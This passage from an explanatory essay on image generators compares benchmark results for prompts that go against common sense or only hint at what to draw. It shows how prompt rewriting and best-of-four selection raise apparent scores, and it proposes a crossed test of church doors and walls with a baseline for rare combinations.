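| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

When a model scored below 0.5 on an ordinary scene, the researchers set its scores on both changed versions to zero, so part of the drop for weaker models comes from this scoring rule. The middle column is closest to the door test because the prompt states what to draw, and the model only has to go against habit to draw it. Replacing the names of the key objects or attributes with descriptions raised the score in this column for all ten open models, by 0.09 for FLUX.2-dev and by less for the others. This may be because a name brings its usual context with it, or because a description is clearer.

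Newer models handle such requests better. On GenOlympiad's hard prompts that go against common sense, Hu and colleagues report strict scores of 7.0 for GPT-Image-1, 10.1 for GPT-Image-1.5, 14.0 for GPT-Image-2 and 23.0 for GPT-Image-2.5. Nano Banana Pro scored highest among the image generators, with 27.8.

### World knowledge from outside the image generator

A generator can also fail because it hasn't worked out what the prompt refers to. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, test this with 1,000 prompts that avoid naming the thing to draw, such as one for the plant people often give on Mother's Day. GPT-4o grades each picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the intended meaning (C), realism (R) and aesthetic quality (A). The overall score is

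(0.7C + 0.2R + 0.1A) / 2

A realistic and beautiful picture of the wrong plant therefore still gets 0.3. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.50 and Qwen-Image 0.62. When GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to name the answer, in this case "carnation", the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.88. The generators could draw many of the right things but had not identified them from the clues. BAGEL, which can reason in text before it draws, scored 0.52 on the original prompts without this reasoning and 0.70 with it.

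WISE scores from different papers often can't be compared. *ToolArtist* (2026) gives the weights as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which would raise the score for the picture of the wrong plant to 0.6. A newer version of the benchmark scores only whether the picture gets the relevant fact right. On that version, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists 87.6 per cent for Nano Banana Pro, 79.5 for Qwen-Image 2.0 and 56.5 for FLUX.2 Dev.

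NVIDIA's image generator scored 46.3 by itself, 88.6 with language models planning its work, and 91.5 with GPT-6 in that role. The generator was the same each time. The system can search for facts, write a fuller description, have the generator make up to four pictures and keep the best. NVIDIA did not measure how much each of these steps contributes. *World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain for prompts about recent events and niche subjects. Its system searches the web, rewrites the prompt and supplies reference pictures, which raised accuracy from 75.5 to 86.8 without changing the generator.

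When a system like this succeeds, the knowledge may have come from a part other than the image generator. A door that matches its wall is therefore not evidence of what the generator learned from its photographs, as with the hut whose doorway came from a rewritten prompt.

Rewriting the prompt can also help a generator separate things that usually appear together. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the generator's strict score on Hu and colleagues' common-sense group rose from 23.0 to 33.0. Some of that gain could be chance, since a second run without rewriting scored 18.4.

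Choosing the best of several pictures has a similar effect. If a generator puts a panelled door in a stone wall in only 40 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. A user who sees only the best picture would conclude that the generator produces this combination easily, although it fails in 60 per cent of attempts.

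### A crossed test for doors and walls

A proposed test would combine two kinds of wall (rough stone and plaster) with three instructions about the door (plank, panelled or unspecified). All six prompts would ask for the entrance front of a church, so a door is likely to be visible. With 400 pictures for each prompt, the standard error of any percentage would be at most 2.5 points. *Stranger Things* (2026) has a related design that keeps one object the same while changing its neighbours from typical ones to ones that never occur with it.

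The generator should receive these prompts unaltered, and the researchers should keep every picture. They should also repeat the test at several guidance strengths, including w = 1, where guidance has no effect, because stronger guidance could change both obedience and matching.

People would then classify each door with the wall hidden, and each wall with the door hidden, because someone who sees rough stone may expect a plank door. An image would count as following the prompt only if both the door and the wall matched it. Otherwise a generator could pass by drawing the panelled door but changing the wall to plaster.

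The score for the rare pair needs a baseline. Suppose the generator draws panelled doors correctly in 95 per cent of plaster churches and stone walls correctly in 90 per cent of churches with plank doors. If the two successes were independent, it would draw a panelled door in a stone wall correctly about 86 per cent of the time. If it managed only 50 per cent, the shortfall of about 36 points would measure the added difficulty of combining the two features. Staged prompts could then help show whether the shortfall arises because the generator has learned the usual door and wall as a single pattern, or only because of the prompt's wording at an early step of generation.

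When the prompt doesn't specify the type of door, the score is the share of plank doors in each kind of wall. The last two rows of the table use the rates from the invented census.

| Explanation | Door left open | Panelled door requested in stone |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Matches come from particular photographs, and a search finds the originals | Mostly fails, unless training photographs or copied parts supply the pair |
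| Local consistency | The door takes on the colour and texture of the wall beside it | Panels appear, but the door looks rough or the nearby wall becomes smoother |
| Choice of photographs | Plank doors on about 95% of stone and 20% of plaster churches | Can succeed if door and wall are separate |
| Building practice | Plank doors on about 60% of stone and 20% of plaster churches | Can succeed if door and wall are separate |

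Distinguishing photographers' choices from building practice requires comparing the results of the open prompts with a census of real buildings. Whether a generator produces a rare combination on request is not enough to separate the two. A generator can also fit more than one row of the table, because the explanations can overlap. Adding the earlier comparison of a chapel with a cathedral would help isolate local consistency.

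In the invented census, a panelled door in a stone wall is rare only in the photographs, since 40 per cent of the region's stone churches have a door other than a plank one. The test should therefore include a second pair that is equally rare in the photographs but that builders almost never made. If the parts of both pairs are equally easy to draw, a generator that learned only from the photographs' frequencies should have about equal difficulty with both. A generator that drew the panelled door much more readily would have to be using other information about buildings, perhaps from captions or from photographs of other kinds of building.
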